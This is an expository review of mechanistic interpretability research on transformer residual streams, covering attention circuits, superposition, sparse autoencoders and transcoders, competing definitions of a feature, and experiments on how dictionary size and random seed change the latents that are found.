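# How the definition of a feature and the treatment of attention affect what is found in a transformer's residual stream

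## Residual stream, attention heads and sparse dictionaries

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out how it computes its answers. Much of this work is on transformers, the architecture behind language models such as GPT-4 and Claude. As a transformer processes a text, it keeps a long vector of numbers for every token (a word or a piece of a word). A single number in that vector rarely means anything by itself, so researchers describe the vector as a combination of "features", ideally things a person can recognise, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge or a passage in Korean. They disagree about what qualifies as a feature and about how to handle attention, the mechanism that carries information from one token to another.

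### How the residual stream builds up

A language model first turns each token into a vector, the token's embedding. Each layer in turn then adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it, and the running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output to it.

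Layers usually come in pairs, an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron). Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, write the update as follows, with $h^{\ell}$ for the stream after the pair numbered $\ell$:

$$b^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + \text{Attention}(\text{LayerNorm}(h^{\ell-1}))$$

$$h^{\ell} = b^{\ell} + \text{MLP}(\text{LayerNorm}(b^{\ell}))$$

The formulas below omit LayerNorm, which rescales a vector to a standard size and is a linear map plus a constant if its scale factor is treated as fixed. Token positions exchange information only in the attention layer, since the MLP layer works on each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream at the final position into logits, one number for every token that could come next. Because the stream is a sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers, the logits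 split exactly into a direct contribution from each attention head, each MLP layer and the embedding, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) show in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

The individual coordinates of the stream have no special status or, as Elhage and colleagues put it, the stream has no privileged basis. Rotating the whole stream and applying the opposite rotation to every matrix that takes input from it would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are MLP neurons that have to communicate through it. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model there are about 100 neurons per dimension in the earlier layers and another 100 in the later ones.

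### One attention head

An attention layer consists of several heads, which run in parallel and each add their own output to the stream. Write $x_i$ for the stream at position $i$. A head has three matrices that map the stream to much shorter vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers: a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$. The attention score compares the query at the current position $i$ with the key at position $j$, which is either an earlier position or $i$ itself:

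$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vector. The softmax function then converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})}$$

These weights are the attention pattern. The head uses them to average the values, and a fourth matrix maps the average back to the full width of the stream:

$$\text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$$

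The four matrices only ever act in pairs, which becomes visible when one substitutes the definitions:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

with $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. The query and key matrices form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The value and output matrices form the OV circuit, which determines what the head moves once it attends there.

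Elhage and colleagues found a side effect of this separation of the QK and OV circuits in small models with one attention layer and no MLP layers. A single head can raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". To do so, its QK circuit must make "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit must raise the probability of "mind" and "bay" when "keep" is attended to. But the OV circuit's output depends only on "keep", not on which word attends to it, so the head necessarily also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

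For a fixed attention pattern, the head's output is a linear function of the stream. Elhage and colleagues recorded the patterns in one run of an attention-only model and reused them in a second, which made the logits linear in the input tokens. The pattern itself is not a linear function of the stream, because each score multiplies two stream vectors together and the softmax lowers the weight on the other positions when the weight on one rises.

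Holding attention weights fixed can hide a component's effect on a head's output. Suppose a head has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three positions, so the softmax gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Along some output direction, the OV circuit maps the first position to 1 and the other two to 0, so the head adds 0.67 to the stream. If we then add to the third position's vector a component that $W_V$ maps to zero but that raises the position's score from 0 to 3, the weights become 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67, and the head adds only 0.24. With the old weights, we would still compute 0.67 and conclude that the new component had no effect. Many such components exist, because when $W_V$ maps thousands of dimensions to 128, its null space has nearly as many dimensions as the stream.

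Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which change how the attention score is computed from the residual stream according to the positions of the two tokens. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) note in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that the score in these models also depends on positional information that the stream does not contain.

### Why single neurons are poor units

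An MLP layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function $g$ to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. This is the same as a sum over neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_u g(w^{\text{in}}_u \cdot x)\, w^{\text{out}}_u$$

Each neuron responds to one input direction and adds one output direction to the stream. Because $g$ acts on each neuron separately, neurons have a special status that the coordinates of the stream lack. This gave researchers some reason to hope that each neuron would stand for one thing, but many do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic.

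The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced this effect in a network small enough to inspect. The network compresses a vector $x$ of feature values into fewer dimensions, $h = Wx$, and is trained to reconstruct it as $x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five always-active features and two dimensions, it stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was usually zero, it stored more features than it had dimensions.

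Sparsity matters because interference between features is harder to remove when several are active at once. Five directions spaced evenly round a circle are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at 0.31 on each of its neighbours. A negative bias of that size, followed by ReLU, removes the false reading. But if both neighbours of an inactive feature are active at once, the false readings add up to 0.62 and the bias is too small to remove them. This happens less often when features are rarer. The same reasoning applies to the residual stream, where the features would outnumber the dimensions, though Elhage and colleagues note that it is very unclear how far results from such toy networks generalise to real ones.

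Neurons can become polysemantic even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a model with one binary neuron and four mutually exclusive inputs, each followed by a different token. The model's average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires on only one input and about 0.7 if it fires on two, so training for prediction favours the polysemantic neuron. This is one reason the group stopped trying to design networks with monosemantic neurons and instead decomposed ordinary networks after training.

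### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The tool for that decomposition is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It has many more units than the activation vector has dimensions, and its training pushes it to rebuild each vector from only a few of them. The units are called latents here, although many papers call them features outright. An encoder computes how active each latent is, and a decoder adds up the directions of the active ones:

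$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the activations times a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) also multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction. Without that factor, an SAE could shrink the activations $z$ and lengthen the directions to match, which would lower the penalty but leave the reconstruction unchanged.

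The penalty is a proxy for the number of active latents, which researchers want to limit, but it also biases every activation downwards. If a single latent with a unit direction would fit a vector exactly at strength $a$, the loss is lowest at $a - \lambda/2$. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid this bias with a TopK rule, keeping the $k$ largest activations, setting the rest to zero, and training on reconstruction error alone.

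Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle-layer residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet. In the largest, about 65 percent of the latents were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and only 7 percent were dead. Academic work usually uses smaller dictionaries. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses about 16,000 latents for each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B in its circuit experiments, or 425,984 in total, compared with the model's 239,616 MLP neurons.

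The SAE loss does not depend on what the network does with the vector afterwards. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage because a latent's downstream effects can then serve as an independent check. They also preferred a simple encoder to stronger dictionary-learning algorithms because they were concerned that the stronger ones might extract features that the network itself cannot read.

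A transcoder differs from an SAE in one respect: it predicts a layer's output instead of rebuilding the vector that it receives. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train it on the input $x$ of an MLP layer with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{TC} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where $\text{TC}(x)$ has the same encoder and decoder form as before. The change pays off when one wants to trace how latents affect each other. With SAEs on either side of an MLP layer, the effect of an earlier latent on a later one runs through all the neurons in between and varies from input to input. With transcoders, the direct effect at the same position is the earlier latent's activation times the dot product of its decoder direction with the later latent's encoder direction, and that dot product is the same for every input. The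 gain did not appear to cost interpretability. When the researchers inspected 50 random latents of each type from the model Pythia-410M, without knowing which was which, they judged 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the SAE's interpretable. There is also a cross-layer version, which, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, takes in the input of one MLP layer and learns to predict contributions to the outputs of all the MLP layers downstream.

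Recent work on transcoders makes the case against neurons less clear-cut. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared 13 openly available transcoders with the MLP layers they imitate and found that many latents are near copies of a single neuron, with almost the same input and output directions. In late layers of Gemma models, these near copies account for 58 percent of latent activations at 1 billion parameters and 83 percent at 27 billion. Neurons were about as interpretable as latents at their strongest activations, but less so over their full range. The gap was largest for specific two-word phrases, where the best-matching latent fired on the phrase in about three quarters of cases and the best-matching neuron almost never did. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) concludes that any new dictionary method should be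 compared with plain neurons. This comparison is impossible in the residual stream, which has no neurons.

### L0 and reconstruction error

Researchers usually judge a dictionary by two numbers, L0 and reconstruction error. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Reconstruction error is the mean squared distance between the original vectors and the rebuilt ones, often expressed as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average vector.

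Suppose two tokens have activation vectors (3, 4) and (3, 0.5), and a dictionary has three latents with directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The first vector equals $5d_3$, so one latent reconstructs it exactly. Approximating the second as $3d_1$ leaves a squared error of 0.25. L0, the average number of active latents per token, is then 1, and the mean squared error is 0.125. Predicting the mean vector, (3, 2.25), for both tokens would give an error of 3.06, so the dictionary leaves about 4 percent of the variance unexplained. If $d_2$ also fires at 0.5 on the second token, the error falls to zero and L0 rises to 1.5.

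The same dictionary could rebuild the first vector as $3d_1 + 4d_2$, again without error. But those activations sum to 7 instead of 5, so the penalty favours the single latent $d_3$, even if later layers used $d_1$ and $d_2$ as separate variables.

On real models the error is far from zero. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues used fewer than 300 latents per token on average and explained at least 65 percent of the variance. The seriousness of such an error depends on how it is measured. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's residual stream with the output of their largest SAE, the SAE preserved 98.2 percent of the performance that is lost when the stream is set to zero. The resulting prediction loss, however, matched that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

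An SAE can have a low L0 and a low reconstruction error without learning good latents. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could assign a latent to every possible vector, which would give perfect reconstruction with an L0 of 1 but reveal no structure. Experiments on synthetic data, where the true features are known, show less extreme versions of the problem. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a TopK SAE with an L0 of about 13 had a reconstruction error of 0.0003 but closely matched only 11 percent of the true features that the synthetic model represented well. With an L0 of 4, the SAE matched all of them, although its error was over thirty times larger. In the toy experiments in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), SAEs whose L0 was set too low mixed correlated features together, which let them reconstruct better than the correct dictionary would at the same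 L0.

Researchers choose the true features of toy data in advance, but nobody can do that for a language model, and its true features may depend on how "feature" is defined. The first question is therefore whether researchers find different features in a residual stream when they turn different definitions into training targets.

The second question is whether leaving attention out changes the set of features or only the explanation. An SAE reconstructs the vector at each position separately, and a transcoder for an MLP layer also works on one position at a time, so neither takes account of where the heads attend. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that a map of how features influence one another, if it treats attention patterns as constants, leaves out why a head attended to one token and not another. An explanation with that gap could still contain the right features.

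## What researchers mean by a feature

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by 29 researchers, that there is still no satisfying formal definition of a feature. They too prefer the term "latent", because "feature" already refers to several different ideas.

### The definitions in use

Researchers informally use "feature" to mean a noticeable property of the input that the model represents and that they can manipulate with sensible results. The best-known example is the Golden Gate Bridge latent that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It activates on mentions of the bridge, and when they forced it to a high value, the model talked only about the bridge and claimed to be the bridge itself.

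SAE training is based on a different idea of a feature, as a direction or dictionary element that helps describe the activations compactly. One way to make this precise is to look for the dictionary that describes the activations in the fewest bits. This definition depends only on the activation vectors, not on what the network does with them.

Many researchers compare interpretability to decompiling a program and define features as the variables of the network's algorithm. In this sense, a feature is a variable that the network itself uses in later computations. To make this exact, one can draw the network as a graph, with features as nodes and their effects on each other as connections, and choose the features that make the whole graph simplest.

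Researchers often assume that properties of the input and variables of the computation are the same things. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes features both as functions that recognise properties of the input and as the fundamental computational units of the network. But a network could also use variables that correspond to no property of the input. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) gives the example of "ID" vectors, which may link pieces of information by reference, much as a numbered cloakroom ticket links a coat to its owner without describing either.

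In "Toy Models of Superposition", Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature. They rejected "any function of the input" because "cat" and "car" seem to be features in a way that "cat + car" does not. They also rejected "any property that people can understand" because AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, might rely on a chemical pattern that nobody understands yet. They settled on a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They admitted that this definition is slightly circular and warned against committing to any definition too early. Their definition is also hard to apply because it refers to a larger network that nobody has trained.

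*Toy Models of Superposition* defines each coordinate of the input vector as a feature, so the question of what counts as a feature does not arise in its models. Recovering these coordinates is a real test of an SAE, but the test assumes that the data consist of such features.

### Ten colours and ten shapes

Coloured shapes illustrate how these definitions differ. Olah (2023) borrowed the example from neuroscience in *Distributed Representations* to compare networks that have one unit for each whole object, such as a red circle, with networks that have separate units for colours and shapes.

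Take 10 colours and 10 shapes, which combine into 100 objects. Suppose that for an object with colour $c$ and shape $s$ the residual stream contains the vector

$$x = u_c + v_s$$

where the 20 directions $u$ and $v$ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Two quite different dictionaries can rebuild all 100 vectors exactly:

| | Dictionary of properties | Dictionary of objects |
|---|---|---|
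| Number of latents | 20 | 100 |
| Direction of a latent | $u_c$ or $v_s$ | $(u_c + v_s)/\sqrt{2}$ |
| Latents active per object (L0) | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of activations | 2 | $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ |

A penalty on the sum of activations favors latents for objects over latents for properties, provided the SAE has enough latents to represent the objects. Allowing for the shrinkage the penalty causes, the lowest possible loss is $2\lambda - \lambda^2/2$ with properties and $\sqrt{2}\lambda - \lambda^2/4$ with objects. The loss with objects is smaller for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 2, and the property latents switch off at $\lambda = 2$.

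With only 20 latents, however, the dictionary of properties does better unless the penalty is large, because it still covers every object. A dictionary of objects could cover just 20 of the 100. For any other object, the closest single latent would share only its colour or its shape and leave three quarters of the vector's squared length unexplained.

Between these sizes, the SAE may mix the two. Suppose it has 40 latents and the 20 most common objects make up 80 percent of the data. It could give each of those objects its own latent and use the 20 property latents for the rest, for an L0 of 1.2. The "red" latent would then fire on all red things except the common ones. Researchers call this feature absorption. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a latent that fires on words beginning with "e" but not on "elephant", which has its own latent. A TopK SAE with 100 latents would have to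 use the object dictionary if $k = 1$, but if $k = 2$ its training objective would not favor either dictionary.

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy* tested a smaller version, in which a network stored two features of each kind in two dimensions. In the first dataset, the two active features always had equal strength, and the SAEs mostly learned pairs. A commenter objected that pairs are the natural description of such data, for the reason in the last row of the table, and one of the experimenters agreed that the pairs were that dataset's true features. But when the strengths varied independently, the SAEs found the pairs even more cleanly. The penalty can also explain this. If each strength is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, the activations add up to 1 on average with single-feature latents and to 0.94 with pair latents.

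A definition based on manipulation does not distinguish the two dictionaries. To turn a red circle into a blue one, a researcher can swap the red latent for the blue one in one dictionary, or the red-circle latent for the blue-circle one in the other, and either edit adds exactly $u_{\text{blue}} - u_{\text{red}}$ to the stream. The definition based on neurons in a sufficiently large network may also admit both dictionaries, because such a network might have neurons for red and also for red circles.

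Which dictionary is more compact depends on what is counted. Picking one of 100 objects takes $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits, and so does picking one of 10 colours and one of 10 shapes. If the code does not build in the rule that every object has exactly one colour and one shape, it must specify which 2 of the 20 colour and shape latents are active, which takes $\log_2 190 \approx 7.6$ bits. However, a full description also includes the dictionary itself, and the object dictionary has five times as many directions as the colour and shape dictionary.

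Applying the computational definition requires looking at the later layers. If they contain one neuron that responds to anything red and another that responds to any circle, the model uses the properties. If they instead contain 100 neurons that each respond to a single object, it uses the objects. The activations $x$ are identical in both cases, so an SAE trained on them would learn the same dictionary for both models. For at least one of the models, this dictionary would not consist of the variables that the model uses.

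Activations can still rule some possibilities out. Olah points out that in a network with one neuron per object, a later neuron can respond to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles or white circles. A linear function of $x = u_c + v_s$ cannot do this. Its value is always a number for the colour plus a number for the shape, so its values for the first two objects must have the same sum as its values for the other two. Olah also warns against relying on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a concept in the activations. In the network with one neuron per object, a linear probe would detect "red" by adding up the neurons for all red objects, even though that network has no red feature.

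### Features of the activations and features of the model

Critics of SAEs generalize from this kind of case, arguing that researchers who decompose each layer's activations in isolation will probably find features of the activations and not of the model. They describe three other ways this can happen, besides the missed composition of colours and shapes.

Activations can contain structure that the model never uses. Suppose a model computes some function of two numbers. In the data, every pair happens to lie on a complicated curve, but the model treats the numbers as unrelated. An SAE would still devote latents to the curve. Real text has many regularities, and a finite model cannot use them all. Sharkey and colleagues cite a result consistent with this concern. SAEs trained on general pretraining text mostly lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chats had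 them. The variables a model uses should not depend on which texts are later used to train an SAE, although an SAE can also miss a variable because its training texts rarely activate it.

One reply is that researchers can check which latents affect the model's output and ignore the others, or include those effects in the training target. The critics accept this but see it as a concession, because both methods add information about the model's later computation.

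A dictionary can also capture the right structure but divide it in ways that don match how the model uses it. For example, if activations lie along a curve in ten dimensions, an SAE with 500 latents might cut the curve into 500 short segments, each with its own latent. The model's later layers might use only 100 directions, which distinguish points very finely along a few stretches that matter for its predictions and coarsely elsewhere. Researchers can't identify those stretches from the shape of the curve.

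Defenders of SAEs answer that this problem, like the one with colours and shapes, is about the level of description, and that several levels can be useful. If a later neuron responds to red, an analysis with object latents will show ten equally strong connections, one from each red object, and a researcher can work out that the neuron responds to red. Someone who knows which concepts a model represents, but not how it divides them up, already knows a great deal. Critics reply that the same argument would justify using the raw coordinates of the stream, which also contain all the information and have no reconstruction error, and that a decomposition is meant to save researchers the work of piecing the variables together.

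The last case concerns by-products of computation. Suppose an MLP layer approximates $x^2$ with ten ReLU neurons. Their activations form a ten-dimensional vector, but the layer's output matrix uses only one direction, the weighted sum that approximates $x^2$. An SAE trained on the activations cannot distinguish this direction from the others. A researcher could find it in a single small circuit by looking at the output matrix. But if a layer of 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 such functions with ten neurons each, every neuron takes part in 20 of them on average, and the useful directions are much harder to find. The SAE's latents might still look interpretable, because each would fire on inputs related to some function.

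This last case applies less directly to the residual stream than to the neurons inside an MLP layer, because the output matrix discards the unused directions before they reach the stream. However, a function that the model computes over several layers could still leave intermediate results in the stream. Transcoders avoid part of the problem because they predict the layer's output, but an ordinary transcoder is a sum of ReLU units, so it would need several latents to approximate $x^2$.

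These constructed examples all prove that an SAE can find the wrong variables, but not that it usually does so in a language model. Researchers have perhaps identified computational variables with confidence only in toy models that solve algorithmic tasks, and even there it can take several attempts. For example, a small transformer that performs modular addition (addition on a clock face) uses sines and cosines of its inputs. Researchers first concluded that its MLP layer multiplies them, and later hypothesized that it does so by subtracting two approximate squares. A further study found that the layer approximates an integral.

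### Animals and their attributes

Even a complete list of a model's variables might not form a dictionary. Suppose a model represents 1,000 animals in a subspace of only 50 dimensions, and that 50 directions in this subspace stand for attributes such as size and furriness. Some circuits respond to particular animals, for instance to retrieve facts about elephants. Others respond to an attribute, for instance to connect furry animals with allergies. The same activation vector $a$ then has two descriptions:

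$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} c_i f_i = \sum_{j=1}^{50} c'_j f'_j$$

where $f_i$ and $f'_j$ are the directions for animals and attributes, and $c_i$ and $c'_j$ are their strengths. Each sum is already the whole vector, so a dictionary that contained all 1,050 features at their proper strengths would produce $2a$. Halving every strength repairs the reconstruction but spoils the explanation. A circuit that responds to elephants would then appear to get half its input from the elephant latent and the other half from 50 attributes. A dictionary with only one of the two sets makes one group of circuits look simple and the other look hopelessly tangled.

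The example assumes, as is common, that every feature is a single number and that a dot product with the activation vector approximately recovers it. It does not make a third common assumption, that the activation vector is the sum of all the features. This third assumption does not follow from the other two, although researchers often think it does.

Some researchers object that if an elephant is just a bundle of attributes, then the attributes are the real features and the model has no separate concept of an elephant. A model with such a concept could represent a tiny, furry, pink elephant and distinguish it from a rabbit with the same attributes. Bushnaq, who devised the example, answers that some circuits respond to this specific bundle, and that describing them in terms of 50 attributes misses what they do. He also suggests that the difficulty would largely remain if each animal had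 its own random direction in 50 additional dimensions, though he had not checked this in detail. Researchers do not know how often real circuits differ in this way. One proposed remedy is to decompose the model's weights into circuits first, then infer the features from the directions that each circuit uses.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak linear representation hypothesis, that models represent some concepts as directions, from a strong one, that models represent all concepts this way. They consider the weak version well supported by probes, experiments that steer models along a direction, and the interpretable latents of SAEs. They also cite work that found the strong version false for some models.

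The strong feature hypothesis adds that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation. If it were true, a large enough catalogue of latents would describe a model completely. The catalogue would be long, since *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* puts the number of features in large models at hundreds of millions or more. The hypothesis matters for safety because some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous.

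Smith, who works on SAEs, doubts that such a catalogue is possible. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which makes sense only to someone who knows the program. A network could have similar variables, and no collection of texts that activate them would explain them. It is also not obvious what counts as a single meaning. "Dog" seems simple, but so does "greyhound", and a network might represent either, both or neither with its own direction. Even knowing that a latent fires on Arabic text does not tell us whether the model recognises Arabic by its letters, its grammar or some other means.

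Smith's deeper objection is that a system's knowledge need not be represented anywhere in particular. AlphaZero, a chess program, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. It may rank one move above another because the search favoured it. The ranking is then explicit, but the reasons for it may not be. Language models are not built with such a search, so the example shows only that this kind of knowledge is possible. But if some of a language model's abilities work this way, features may be occasional by-products of circuits rather than their components.

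Researchers can still find a particular feature and show that it matters. The objections are to the claim that a list of features could be complete, and Smith himself accepts the weak hypothesis and still considers SAEs useful.

Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, asks a related question from the philosophy of language, which is whether latents are the parts that make up the meanings of words. If they are, the vector for "king" might mean what it does because it combines features such as "royal" and "masculine". Grindrod defends the rival view, holism, which says that words get their meanings from their relations to other words. An SAE's success at rebuilding vectors does not settle which view is right. One could print every English word on its own sheet of paper, cut the sheets into strips and rebuild many words from shared strips, but the strips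 would not be parts of the words' meanings.

Grindrod then looks at what latents respond to. Four latents of an SAE by Bricken and colleagues contribute noticeably on the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. One fires on forms of "grow" and accounts for nearly all of the word's core meaning, so the others add little. A random sample of 25 latents from Gemma-2-2B includes one for roofing materials and one for aviation rules and pilot credentials, both much too specific to be basic parts of meaning. Grindrod concludes that latents are meaningful units on a par with words, and that they can be more or less similar to words and to each other.

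The samples are small, and Grindrod relies largely on machine-written labels, at least one of which seemed partly wrong on inspection. The conclusion also doesn't apply to features of the model. A latent for roofing materials is unlikely to be a basic part of meaning, but later layers might still use it as a variable.

### From memorised cases to computational variables

Another response to the dispute is to stop looking for a single correct level and treat features as lying on a spectrum. At one end, each feature represents a single memorised input. Further along, features sort inputs into cases, as the object latents do, and at the far end they are the variables of the network's algorithm. As an SAE grows, it may move towards memorisation, with latents that represent first the 20 properties, then the 100 objects, and eventually every individual vector, which is the extreme that Gao and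 colleagues warn of.

Features at every level can be useful. If a model treats all pictures of the same kind of object alike, such as all pictures of red circles, a tester can check 100 kinds of object instead of every possible picture, whether or not the model uses those 100 categories. Some knowledge, such as celebrities' birthdays, probably has no simpler form than a list. A model that knows these birthdays has presumably memorised them one by one, so a separate feature for each may describe the model correctly.

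The level matters most when a researcher wants to predict what a model will do with something new. Suppose the SAE was trained on 99 of the 100 coloured shapes, and each object latent fires only when both colour and shape match. No latent fires for the missing object, so the SAE reconstructs nothing. But a model that uses colour and shape as separate variables would process the new object like any other, and the dictionary of properties would reconstruct it exactly.

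## How the training target changes the features found

The coloured shapes show that a dictionary's size and training loss can determine what it contains. To test whether this also happens in language models, researchers keep the model fixed and change one thing at a time: the number of latents, the random seed, or what the dictionary is trained to reproduce. A difference between two dictionaries means little by itself, because training starts from random weights and even two runs of the same method produce different dictionaries. Unlike some newer dictionaries, the ones in these experiments don't learn from what attention moves between tokens.

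### Larger dictionaries

Many researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find a model's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) made this hope testable by defining a canonical set of units as one that is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They tested completeness by moving latents between SAEs of different sizes, a method they call stitching, and atomicity by training an SAE on the latents of another SAE.

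Stitching is possible because an SAE's output is a sum over latents, to which a latent from another SAE can be added. For each latent in the larger SAE, the researchers found the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They called the latent novel if this similarity fell below a threshold. Adding a novel latent should reduce the smaller SAE's error, because it supplies missing information. Adding any other latent should increase the error by counting the same information twice, so the researchers swapped these latents in groups, removing the smaller SAE's versions as they inserted the larger SAE's.

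They applied this to eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, for the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and to two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. On GPT-2, adding latents with a best match below 0.7 tended to reduce the error. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's mean squared error was 3.29 on inputs where this latent fires and 2.70 elsewhere. For the larger SAE, the gap was about half as wide (2.52 and 2.23). So part of a small SAE's error comes from information it lacks altogether. By adding novel latents and then swapping groups of latents, the researchers moved in stages from 768 latents to 12,288, and the average error fell at each stage.

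Some of the swapped groups matched one latent in the larger SAE with several in the smaller one, as a "blue square" latent would match both "blue" and "square". This is the reverse of feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace one broad one. To see how common such compositions are, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE reconstructs each direction from about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. For example, the direction of a latent for Albert Einstein decomposes into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

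Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from an ordinary SAE and retraining the encoder made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

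The evidence against completeness is stronger than the evidence against atomicity. The meta-SAE explained 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions, so a good part of the Einstein direction is not a sum of these parts. The decomposition also doesn't show whether later layers respond to Einstein as a whole or to "scientist" and "German" separately, the same difficulty as with the elephant and its attributes. The experiments covered only two models and no very large SAEs. But they establish that changing the dictionary size changes the units found in the same activations, and no size stands out as the right one.

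### Different random seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept even the dictionary size fixed. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The runs differed only in their initial weights. Since an SAE's latents have no fixed order, they paired each latent of one SAE with exactly one of the other to maximize the average similarity. They matched encoder and decoder directions separately, and counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times with a similarity of at least 0.7.

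Only 42 percent of the latents were shared between SAEs trained on the Pythia layer. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. When nine SAEs were trained on the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. The overlap shrank when the SAEs had more latents or allowed more of them to be active at once, and it grew with longer training.

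Many of the unmatched latents have clear descriptions. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict quite reliably which texts activate it. The latent paired with it in the other SAE has a similarity of 0.10 and a vague description about characters inside longer words. A single training run therefore misses latents that a person would consider meaningful.

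Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, investigated where the unmatched latents come from. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. For every latent in one SAE they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent with a similar decoder direction, again with 0.7 as the threshold. About 52 percent of the latents were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the runs, and about 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent. (These numbers are not comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who also required the encoder directions to match.)

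The stable latents carried most of the information. Unstable latents fired less than half as often, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable latent to make the comparison fair. Even then, removing the unstable ones damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far less. Machine-written descriptions mentioned substrings for 39 percent of unstable latents and 11 percent of stable ones, which more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles and groups of related meanings.

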